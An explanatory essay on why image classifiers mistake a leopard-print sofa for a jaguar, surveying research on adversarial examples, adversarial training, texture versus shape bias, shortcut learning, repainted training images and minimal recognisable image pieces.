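A confidence threshold might have caught the error if "studio couch" had been a close second. The user would then have received no answer, which is better than a wrong answer but worse than the right one, which was on the list. Alcorn and colleagues make the same point about their rotated vehicles. These belong to known classes, so the program should name them, and a self-driving car that meets an overturned bus can't just decline to classify it.

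The network scored "jaguar" above "studio couch", although both were among its known classes. Correcting this requires reversing their order. The forced choice that Khurshudov complains of is real, but it did not cause this error.

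## Small deliberate changes to an image

A small change to an image can be enough to reverse the order of two class scores. To make an adversarial example, someone takes a picture that a network classifies correctly and uses a program to search for a change that raises a wrong class's score. A person may see no difference between the altered picture and the original. In a well-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), GoogLeNet labelled a very slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon.

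### The limit on the change

Researchers limit the change, because otherwise the search could simply paint a gibbon over the panda. The usual limit is a perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon):

|new value − old value| ≤ ε, for every colour value of every pixel

Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255. With a bound of ε = 4/255, a blue value of 100 can change to any value from 96 to 104. Tests on ImageNet often use this bound, and tests on the small CIFAR-10 photographs often use 8/255. Another kind of bound limits the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest hardly change.

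Each bound allows only a small part of the changes that people ignore. Moving the whole panda a few pixels sideways would exceed both bounds, although people would still see a panda.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with a simple sum. Suppose that a network has a single layer, and that its "jaguar" score minus its "couch" score is

gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

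where each x is a colour value and each w is its weight. Now raise every x that has a positive weight by ε, and lower every x that has a negative weight by ε. Every term grows, and the gap grows by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, and n is the number of colour values.

CaffeNet's input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, no colour value changes by more than one step out of 255. With m at 0.01 (an invented figure), the gap shifts by about 6.1 points in favour of "jaguar". If "couch" was 3 points ahead, with 95 percent of the two classes' combined probability, "jaguar" is now 3.1 points ahead, with just over 95 percent.

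Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the gap, because each value is equally likely to go up or down and most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical change in the gap is ε × m × √n, or about 0.015, roughly 400 times smaller than the deliberate change produces. A network can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a change that is no larger but whose effects add up.

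Real networks have many layers, so Goodfellow and colleagues calculated which way each pixel should move to increase the penalty for the right class, then moved every pixel that way by ε. On handwritten digits, this single step made the network misclassify 89.4 percent of the pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in the wrong answers. The digits have far fewer pixels than a photograph, so the step was large, a quarter of the full brightness range. People can still read such digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.

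The success of one straight step suggests that the network's scores change roughly in proportion to the pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within separate flat-sided regions of the input space, and the paper reports that an image and its altered copy lie in different regions. The path between them is also less linear than a path in a random direction. These findings rule out a strictly linear explanation, but the small changes can still add up if most of them keep pushing the score the same way, which they can do across many regions.

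A bigger gap in the explanation is that it doesn't cover why training would give weight to patterns too faint for people to notice.

### Fragile patterns that help with real photographs

According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the weights are there because the faint patterns really do help to classify photographs. They define a feature as any number that can be computed from a picture, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

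usefulness = average of y × feature

robust usefulness = average of y × feature, after the worst change that the bound allows

Suppose a measure of furriness has a usefulness of 0.5 and an allowed change can shift it by 0.1, so its robust usefulness is 0.4. A faint pattern in the pixels might have a usefulness of 0.6, but if an allowed change can shift it by 0.9, its robust usefulness is −0.3 and it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training takes account only of usefulness, not robust usefulness, so it does not favour furriness over the faint pattern.

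To show that such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that all appear to have the wrong label:

1. They took each training photograph, for example of a dog, and picked a target class, for example "cat".
2. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat".
3. They put it in a new training set with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
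4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The target class was chosen at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as changing every dog to a cat and every cat to some other class. A network that learned what dogs look like from the fixed-rule pictures would label real dogs "cat" and do worse than guessing.

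| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, fixed-rule target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10 percent of the time. The new network had apparently learned something about real cats from changes that people can barely see. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both can learn the same faint patterns from similar photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures, adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those pictures.

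Goh replied in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that the alterations might also carry faint traces of ordinary, visible cues. He found that such cues could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy in the random version. The fixed-rule version is less open to this objection because its visible cues mostly point to the wrong class, so it is better evidence despite its lower accuracy.

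Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't carry over to other networks. A new network trained on them doesn't learn to classify real photographs. These examples reflect quirks of one trained network rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that fragile patterns in the data are one sufficient cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples caused by fragile patterns from those caused by quirks, and calls the quirks "adversarial bugs".

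*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some of the fragile patterns may be small pieces of features that are meaningful to people, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a classifier that looks for parts is not automatically protected, because its whisker detector could depend on the same fragile detail. However, researchers have reported some gains in robustness from training on part labels.

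### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training adds a search to every step of ordinary training. For each picture, the program looks for the change within the bound that most increases the penalty, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty on the altered picture, which keeps its original label. As the network improves, the search finds new changes, so the network keeps training against its current weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single-step search and mixed the altered pictures with ordinary ones, which cut the error on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Later versions take several smaller steps in each search, which finds more damaging changes.

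Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same design. The adversarially trained networks averaged 73.1 percent accuracy on unaltered photographs, 8.5 points below the ordinary ones, and 46.7 percent under attack with a bound of 4/255. The most robust of them, a transformer, scored 78.8 percent on unaltered photographs and 62.1 percent under attack. The best ordinary network of any design scored 91.0 percent on unaltered photographs.

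The networks in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier. For some designs, Bunzel also took the ordinary accuracy from the original training recipe rather than an improved one, so the loss of accuracy relative to the best current training is probably greater than 8.5 points.

A small gain in robustness can come with a larger loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compared two versions of one training method on CIFAR-10. Using stronger attacks during training raised accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 50.7 to 51.1 percent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.1 to 78.8 percent.

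### Whether texture reliance has the same cause

Texture reliance and adversarial weakness could both arise because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". The same could apply to a texture, such as the rosettes on a big cat's coat. If the two are the same weakness, fixing either one should fix the other, and researchers have tested this in both directions.

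Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested three networks, and adversarially trained versions of each, on Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images.

| Network | Training | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 26 | 57 | 0.2 |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 65 | 40 | 22 |
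| GoogLeNet | Ordinary | 25 | 70 | 0.1 |
| GoogLeNet | Adversarial | 66 | 44 | 31 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 22 | 76 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 70 | 58 | 36 |

Adversarial training greatly raised the shape bias of all three networks. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 22 percent of silhouettes correctly, compared with 4 percent for the ordinary one. It did worse on photographs cut into squares and shuffled, with 34 percent correct compared with 58 percent.

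These gains seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that strong adversarial training made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to both shape and texture. Part of the disagreement may arise because Chen and colleagues made their silhouettes and shuffled pictures only from photographs that both versions classified correctly, which excluded any that the adversarially trained network could no longer recognise.

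Chen and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the filters in AlexNet and GoogLeNet much smoother, meaning that neighbouring weights differed less. A smooth filter averages nearby pixels, which cancels pixel-sized noise but must also remove some fine surface detail. The higher shape bias could therefore come partly from losing texture information rather than from representing shape better. This can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50's filters did not become smoother on average.

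There is much weaker evidence for the reverse effect, that more shape bias makes a classifier more robust. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Shape bias had no clear relation to accuracy under attack among the models without adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained models, accuracy under attack was highest at a shape bias of about 50 percent and fell beyond that. The attack was very weak, limited to changes of at most half a colour step, but it still cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76 to 18 percent.

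This is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on texture makes networks vulnerable to adversarial changes. Some earlier results had looked more promising. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) reports that training a network to use both shape and texture made it more resistant to Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack. But this attack is an easy test, because a search with several steps can find changes that a single step misses. Gavrikov and Keuper add that many earlier studies compared networks of different designs, so the design could have affected both shape bias and robustness.

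*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) examined whether the scale of detail that a network uses could help explain both its shape bias and its robustness. The study added noise of different coarseness to photographs and measured which noise hurt recognition. Noise hurt people's recognition only within a narrow range of scales, while the networks' range was two to four times as wide. Properties of this range accounted for 51 percent of the differences in shape bias between networks, and for 66 percent of the differences in robustness among adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training increased robustness but made the range even wider, and so less like that of people.

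The two weaknesses can occur separately. A network could resist every change within the bound and still label the sofa a jaguar. A black rosette may differ from the tan fur around it by 100 colour steps or more, so a change of 4 or 8 steps can't hide it. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the rosette is a robust feature. Adversarially trained networks have a higher shape bias, which gives some reason to expect fewer such errors, but the conflict images don't test patterned furniture in ordinary photographs.

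### People and adversarial images

If the fragile patterns are real properties of photographs, people might respond to them slightly too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made alterations that fooled ten convolutional networks at once. They gave each network an extra layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. They limited the alterations to 32 colour steps, which was enough for people to notice but not enough to hide the object.

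Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by noise, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its strength but removed almost all of its effect on two networks that they had held back for testing. People made more errors when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down. When the picture showed neither class, people were more likely than chance to choose the class that the alteration favoured.

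The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that errors rose roughly 4 to 9 percentage points above the control. The same kind of alteration fooled the two test networks 57 to 89 percent of the time.

When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat and dog task, people still made 13.5 percent errors, compared with 8.9 percent in the control, although Elsayed and colleagues had thought that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Such a strong alteration might cover details that people need, so Veerabadran and colleagues also tried bounds of only 2 to 16 steps. They showed people two almost identical copies of a picture side by side, for as long as they wanted, and asked, for example, which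 looked more like a cat. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, people's choices matched the networks' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Alterations made with networks that relied more on shape influenced people more.

Other researchers disagree about how much people and networks have in common when the images are plainly strange, such as television static that a network labels with confidence. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can reliably anticipate the network's label. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found that this agreement was weak, varied a lot between people and images, and fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Someone who must choose between "baseball" and "penguin" for a pattern with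 red stitching can guess well without seeing a baseball. Veerabadran and colleagues' side-by-side test is less open to this problem because both copies show the same object and differ only in faint detail.

Adversarial training doesn't make a network classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two adversarially trained networks labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks tested matched people's choices 49 to 51 percent of the time on the pictures made to make it disagree with another network, about as often as a coin toss would. The majority choice of other people matched a person's choice at least 85 percent of the time.

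Searching for disagreements makes this a severe test, but a network that classified images as people do could still have matched the human judgment every time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. The networks that best resisted small changes agreed with people no more often than the rest did.

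## Whether broader training removes the errors

Adversarial training changes the colour values in a network's training pictures by only a few steps. Karpathy's suggestion on Hacker News would change the training set far more, by adding leopard-patterned objects of many classes. If the set included thousands of leopard-print dresses, bags and curtains, a network that relied heavily on rosettes to identify big cats would misclassify them, and training would reduce the weight it gives to rosettes.

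Khurshudov guessed that networks would rely more on jaw size if the training data included enough leopard-print sofas, but his fourth premise is that there will always be combinations the networks haven't seen. Whether those combinations would still cause errors depends on why networks rely on coat patterns and what they learn when the patterns are no longer reliable.

### Why an easy cue crowds out the others

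Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures but fails on pictures from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons, which were smaller, were in the other two corners. A rule based on outline, position or the number of white pixels would therefore get every picture from that source right, including new ones. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

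Nothing in those training pictures shows that outline is the right feature to classify by. The same is true of photographs of leopards, in which the coat, body and face all correlate with the label.

Once a network has found one cue that works, ordinary training gives it little reason to learn another. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace this to the penalty that training minimises. With two classes, the strength with which a training photograph pushes on the network's weights is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class:

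push = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of the right class − score of the wrong class))

Before any learning, the two scores are equal and the push is 0.5. If the network then learns to use spots, and spots alone put "leopard" 5 points ahead, the push falls to 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. Because the leopard's outline is in the same photograph, filters that might have learned to detect it get the same weak push.

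Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified case with two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly. In that case, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also trained a small network on points in a plane. When they shifted the points slightly, so that horizontal position alone was barely enough to separate the classes, the network did not use vertical position. Longer training and several standard remedies didn't help, but penalising large scores did, because it kept the first feature from using up the training signal.

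Animals can behave similarly. Geirhos and colleagues mention in their 2020 essay that an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a second, equally good signal.

Networks can learn an easy cue instead of a better one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that in tasks where texture determines the class, networks learned from a few coarse patterns although many fine ones predicted the label better. But a network doesn't always keep relying on the cue it learns first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that ResNets trained on pictures of single objects learned colour first but still ended up with a shape bias.

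It's also doubtful that texture is the easier cue for convolutional networks in general. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. In one set, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another, such as an H made of S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and less training to learn the large letter. The result may not carry over to animal coats, because small letters are a different kind of texture from fur. Still, it suggests that something about ImageNet, or the way people train on it, makes texture the easier cue there.

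### Repainting the photographs

The most direct way to make texture unreliable is to replace it. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every photograph in ImageNet, calling the result Stylized-ImageNet. For each photograph, a program picked one of 79,434 paintings at random and transferred its style to the photograph. The method, AdaIN, works on the responses of a convolutional network's filters. For each filter it computes

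new response = spread in painting × (response − average in photograph) ÷ spread in photograph + average in painting

and then turns the new responses back into a picture. A lemur keeps its outline and most of its inner contours but might have the brushwork of a seascape. Since the painting has nothing to do with the class, a network can't use the surface to predict the label.

Small patches of these repainted pictures are much less informative than small patches of ordinary photographs. A BagNet that sees only 9-pixel patches had the right class among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary photographs, but for only 10 percent of repainted ones when trained and tested on those. With 33-pixel patches, it reached 49 percent on the repainted pictures. Repainting therefore leaves some local shape that a network can use without checking how the parts fit together, which may be why training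 on repainted pictures hardly raised the anagram scores.

Training on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent. The table shows how different mixtures of training pictures affected accuracy on ordinary pictures. The last column gives a standard score for finding objects in photographs and drawing boxes around them.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet, first guess (%) | ImageNet, five guesses (%) | Finding objects (score) |
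|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1 | 92.9 | 70.7 |
| Repainted only | 60.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 92.1 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7 | 93.3 | 75.1 |

The 81 percent figure is for the network in the second row, which lost 16 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The gains in the last row come from a different network, so the table doesn't show that one network can achieve both that figure and these gains.

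Training on repainted pictures transferred to ordinary photographs much better than the reverse. The network trained on ordinary photographs had the right class among its five guesses for only 16 percent of repainted pictures, while the network trained on repainted pictures did so for 83 percent of ordinary photographs. The second figure may overstate how well learning shapes prepares a network for surfaces it has never seen, because Geirhos and colleagues started their networks from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, which gave better results. The second network had therefore seen ordinary fur before and may have retained some of what it learned.

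### Whether shape is what helps

Networks trained partly on repainted pictures were also more accurate on images with noise, fog, snow and other damage. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to the networks' reliance on shape, which remains visible when fine surface detail is lost. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by using edge maps, which are white contours on black with no surface detail, to increase shape bias. Their networks were small ResNets with 20 classes. All except the ordinary network trained first on altered pictures and then on a mixture of those and ordinary photographs.

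The answers in this table are for 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape bias is calculated from those answers. The last column averages results over 15 kinds of image damage, each at five strengths.

| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on damaged pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
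| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps and repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

The network trained on plain edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary network but did slightly worse on damaged pictures. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting helps because it shows the network many fairly natural-looking versions of each photograph, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

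This weakens the general case for shape bias but is less relevant to the sofa. Snow and noise damage a picture without adding evidence for a wrong class, whereas a leopard-print cover adds a great deal of such evidence and leaves the picture clear. The cue-conflict images are more like the sofa, and every kind of altered training reduced the number of texture answers on them.

Mummadi and colleagues also found that an ordinary network needs little change to use shape more. They froze its filters and used repainted photographs to adjust only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' responses. Its shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400 conflict images, and its texture answers fell from 39 to 13 out of the 100 whose texture was among its classes.

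Hermann and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a simple classifier to identify the shape or the texture of a conflict image from the responses in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It identified 78 percent of the shapes and 66 percent of the textures, where guessing among the 16 categories would give about 6 percent. The figures for ResNet-50, just before the final averaging, were 66 percent for shape and 81 percent for texture. Both networks therefore had information about shape that they mostly didn't use, since their own answers showed a strong texture bias. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) likewise argues that networks keep some of the predictive power of complex features, and cites work that recovered such features by retraining only the final layer.

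These results count against Khurshudov's pessimism about data. There would never be enough photographs if a network had to learn a sofa's contours from scratch for every new fabric. But if it already detects the contours and only gives them too little weight, training on a modest number of misleading prints might correct the weights for many objects at once.

### Cropping, colour and blur

Hermann and colleagues tested whether changes less extreme than repainting could have the same effect. They found that one standard training step makes texture bias worse. Programs usually cut a random piece out of each photograph, covering 8 to 100 percent of its area, and enlarge it to full size. A small piece of a leopard shows plenty of coat and little of the body, so the network gets many pictures in which only the coat predicts the label. When the researchers used the centre of each photograph instead,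 ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 70.7 percent.

They then distorted colours, blurred pictures and added noise, applying each change to a random half of the pictures. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The last column gives accuracy on drawings of the ImageNet classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) |
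|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + changes to three quarters of pictures | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + training three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

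The share of shape answers more than tripled, so shape bias didn't rise only because texture answers fell. Colour, blur and noise together lowered accuracy by less than one point. The remaining steps lowered it by nearly five more points and barely improved results on sketches, even though they raised shape bias from 36 to 62 percent.

The training task affected shape bias less than the training images did. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph, gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37 percent, compared with 22 percent for ordinary training. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40 percent, so the alterations explain the gain. Training AlexNet to recognize how far an image had been rotated raised its shape bias from 30 to 47 percent but lowered its accuracy by 12 points.

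Replacing convolution had almost no effect on shape bias. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a version that replaced every convolutional layer with local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content. The shape bias was 23 percent with convolution and 20 percent without it. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 15 and 37 percent, and as a group they did no better than ordinary networks.

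### Widening the pools

In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) tried to make a trained network favour shape by altering its design. They spread out the responses that the pooling layers compare, skipping every other position, so that each block covers a wider area with no extra weights to train. They froze the filters of a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and trained only a new final layer on each of six small collections. They also tested a network trained on ImageNet with its convolutional filters spread out in the same way.

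| Pictures | Standard (%) | Wider pooling (%) | Wider filters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 58.7 | 45.0 |

The gains from wider pooling are tiny. Half a percentage point on 1,400 silhouettes is seven pictures, and accuracy on sketches fell. The researchers treat the loss on dogs as a natural consequence of a stronger shape bias, but they inferred that bias from these same results and didn't measure it using images whose shape and texture conflict. The frozen filters were also trained on normally pooled responses, so the wider pooling may simply have given them unfamiliar input.

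That objection doesn't apply to the network with wider filters, which did better on every collection where outlines matter but lost 26.5 points on dog breeds. Many breeds have similar outlines but different coats, as leopards and jaguars do. A change that stops a network from confusing sofas with jaguars could therefore also stop it from distinguishing jaguars from leopards, the skill that had impressed Khurshudov.

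### More pictures or more varied pictures

Khurshudov wrote that larger datasets wouldn't solve the problem, and Geirhos and colleagues largely agreed in their 2020 essay, arguing that the biases in photograph collections are systematic. In the rough illustration used earlier, one couch photograph in 1,300 has a leopard print and there are 3,900 photographs of the spotted cats. A collection a hundred times larger, gathered the same way, would have 100 leopard-print couches and 390,000 cats, so the print would still favour a cat over a couch by 3,900 to 1.

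But a network's response to the same odds can change as the collection grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts:

total length = bits to describe the rule + number of pictures × bits to correct the rule's errors per picture

A simple rule is cheap to describe but needs more corrections. A complex rule pays for itself once

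number of pictures > extra bits to describe it ÷ bits saved per picture

Suppose, with invented figures, that checking the outline as well as the coat takes 20,000 extra bits. If patterned objects are rare, the check might save only 0.01 bits per picture, so it would take 2 million pictures to make up for the extra bits, more than the 1.3 million in ImageNet. If patterned objects are common enough for the check to save 0.1 bits per picture, 200,000 pictures are enough. On this account, more of the same data eventually helps, but more varied data can help much sooner.

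Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to sort handwritten digits into those below and above 5. The colour of a digit was a simple but unreliable clue. Networks trained on few pictures relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape. In another version, the edge of each picture had one of many small patterns that gave more information about the answer. Networks used the digit's shape when they had moderate amounts of data, but with a lot of data they memorised the patterns and relied on those instead. More data therefore made them worse on pictures without the usual patterns.

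Across all their settings, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers used how quickly networks learned each rule to make the predictions. Their digits also have cleanly separate cues, whereas the contour of a leopard's rosette belongs to both the coat and the local shape.

Models trained on captions do better, which fits the idea that broad data helps. CLIP came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' suppression tests, and caption training also greatly raised anagram scores. But the captions may matter as much as the number of pictures. An ImageNet label gives only one class, so the network has to treat spots as evidence for either "jaguar" or "studio couch". A caption such as "leopard print sofa" names the pattern and the object separately, so training on many such captions encourages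 the network to represent both.

### One exception at a time, or a rule

Khurshudov is right that combinations never run out. With 1,000 kinds of object and 50 patterns, there are 50,000 combinations, and a network that needed examples of each would fail on most. But a network that learned to recognise objects and patterns separately would have only 1,050 things to learn. His best example supports this possibility, since he recognised a leopard-print sofa at once although he was fairly sure he had never seen one before.

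Good results on more training pictures can't show which rule a network has learned. Suppose Karpathy's additions include leopard-print dresses and curtains but no leopard-print sofas. Rosettes would then appear on some objects as well as on cats, but they would still distinguish cats from sofas in every training picture. A network could fit these pictures by treating rosettes as evidence of a cat everywhere except on dresses and curtains, or by learning to recognise printed cloth from its folds and weave.

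These possibilities predict different answers on pictures outside the training set:

| Test picture | Separate exceptions | A detector of printed cloth | Prints as weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New leopard-print dress | Dress | Dress | Dress |
| Leopard-print sofa | Big cat | Sofa | Sofa |
| Car painted with rosettes | Big cat | Big cat | Car |

An experiment could train networks on half of all combinations of object and pattern, chosen so that every object and every pattern appears, and test them on the other half. It could also vary the number of objects given patterns in training while keeping the total number of pictures fixed. As that number grows, results on the left-out objects should improve steadily if networks learn that patterns are weak evidence, but change little if they learn a separate exception for each object.

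The existing evidence leans towards networks learning a rule that applies at least partly beyond their training images. The network trained on pictures repainted with the surfaces of paintings gave far fewer texture answers to images with elephant skin or many clocks. Style transfer produced both sets of images, though by different methods, so the network may partly have learned to ignore the traces that style transfer typically leaves. Hermann and colleagues' networks avoid that problem because they trained on photographs with altered colours, blur and noise, without any conflicting textures. They still gave more than three times as many shape answers on the conflict images.

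They also remained far from reliable. The network with the highest shape bias correctly named only 38 percent of the shapes in the conflict images and 30 percent of the sketches. Its texture answers fell only by half, so a leopard print would probably still mislead it sometimes.

A fair test of broader training should also include ordinary photographs of leopards, jaguars and cheetahs. A network that had learned to ignore coat patterns completely would classify the dress, the sofa and the car correctly, but it would have to tell the three cats apart by features such as the shape of their jaws.

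## Recognising animals whose head, tail or eyes are hidden

A classifier that tells leopards from jaguars by the jaw works only on pictures that show the jaw. Many photographs don't, and a rule that required a head would miss animals that people usually still recognise. How much this would reduce accuracy depends on how little of an animal is enough to identify it, and on whether networks can use the same parts as people.

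### The smallest pieces that people recognise

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of a picture from which people can still name the object. They started with ten greyscale pictures, each of a different kind of object, and made five reduced versions of each by cropping it or lowering its resolution. If at least half of the people who saw a version could name the object, the researchers reduced that version in five ways again. They stopped when they reached a piece in which at least half of viewers recognised the object, but fewer than half did in each of its five reduced versions.

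Each person saw only one piece of each picture, because someone who has just seen a whole horse can easily name a blurred piece of it. Testing 3,553 pieces therefore took about 14,000 people, recruited online. They could look at each piece for as long as they liked, and all the pieces appeared at the same enlarged size.

The smallest recognisable pieces could be around 10 by 10 pixels, and recognition dropped suddenly when they were reduced further. Ullman and colleagues report that the most harmful of the five reductions lowered the share of people who named the object by 57 percentage points on average. They also tested several computer models, including a convolutional network. On the pairs of pieces used for this comparison, people's recognition fell by 71 points and the models' by only 14. The models were also worse than people at recognising the minimal pieces before they were reduced.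 The researchers concluded that human vision uses features and processes that these models lacked.

They suggest that a first look brings a few candidates to mind, and that the brain then checks whether the details of the piece fit each one. In a follow-up, they found that recognising such pieces can take seconds of viewing. The proposal resembles the "second look" suggested on Hacker News, except that the check applies only to visible details, so a piece of a horse's leg can pass it even when the head is hidden.

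### Networks have minimal pieces too

Ullman and colleagues tested the models on pieces chosen for people, whereas Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, chose pieces for the networks. They cut every square of a given size out of 500 ImageNet photographs, classified each one, and checked whether moving the square by one pixel or shrinking it by two pixels changed the answer from right to wrong or the reverse. An answer counted as right if the correct class was among the network's five guesses.

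Shrinking a square could change ResNet's result in almost 8 percent of cases when the square was a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, and in almost 2 percent when it was four fifths as wide. People could hardly see the difference between the original and shrunken squares. Training on more cropped pictures reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

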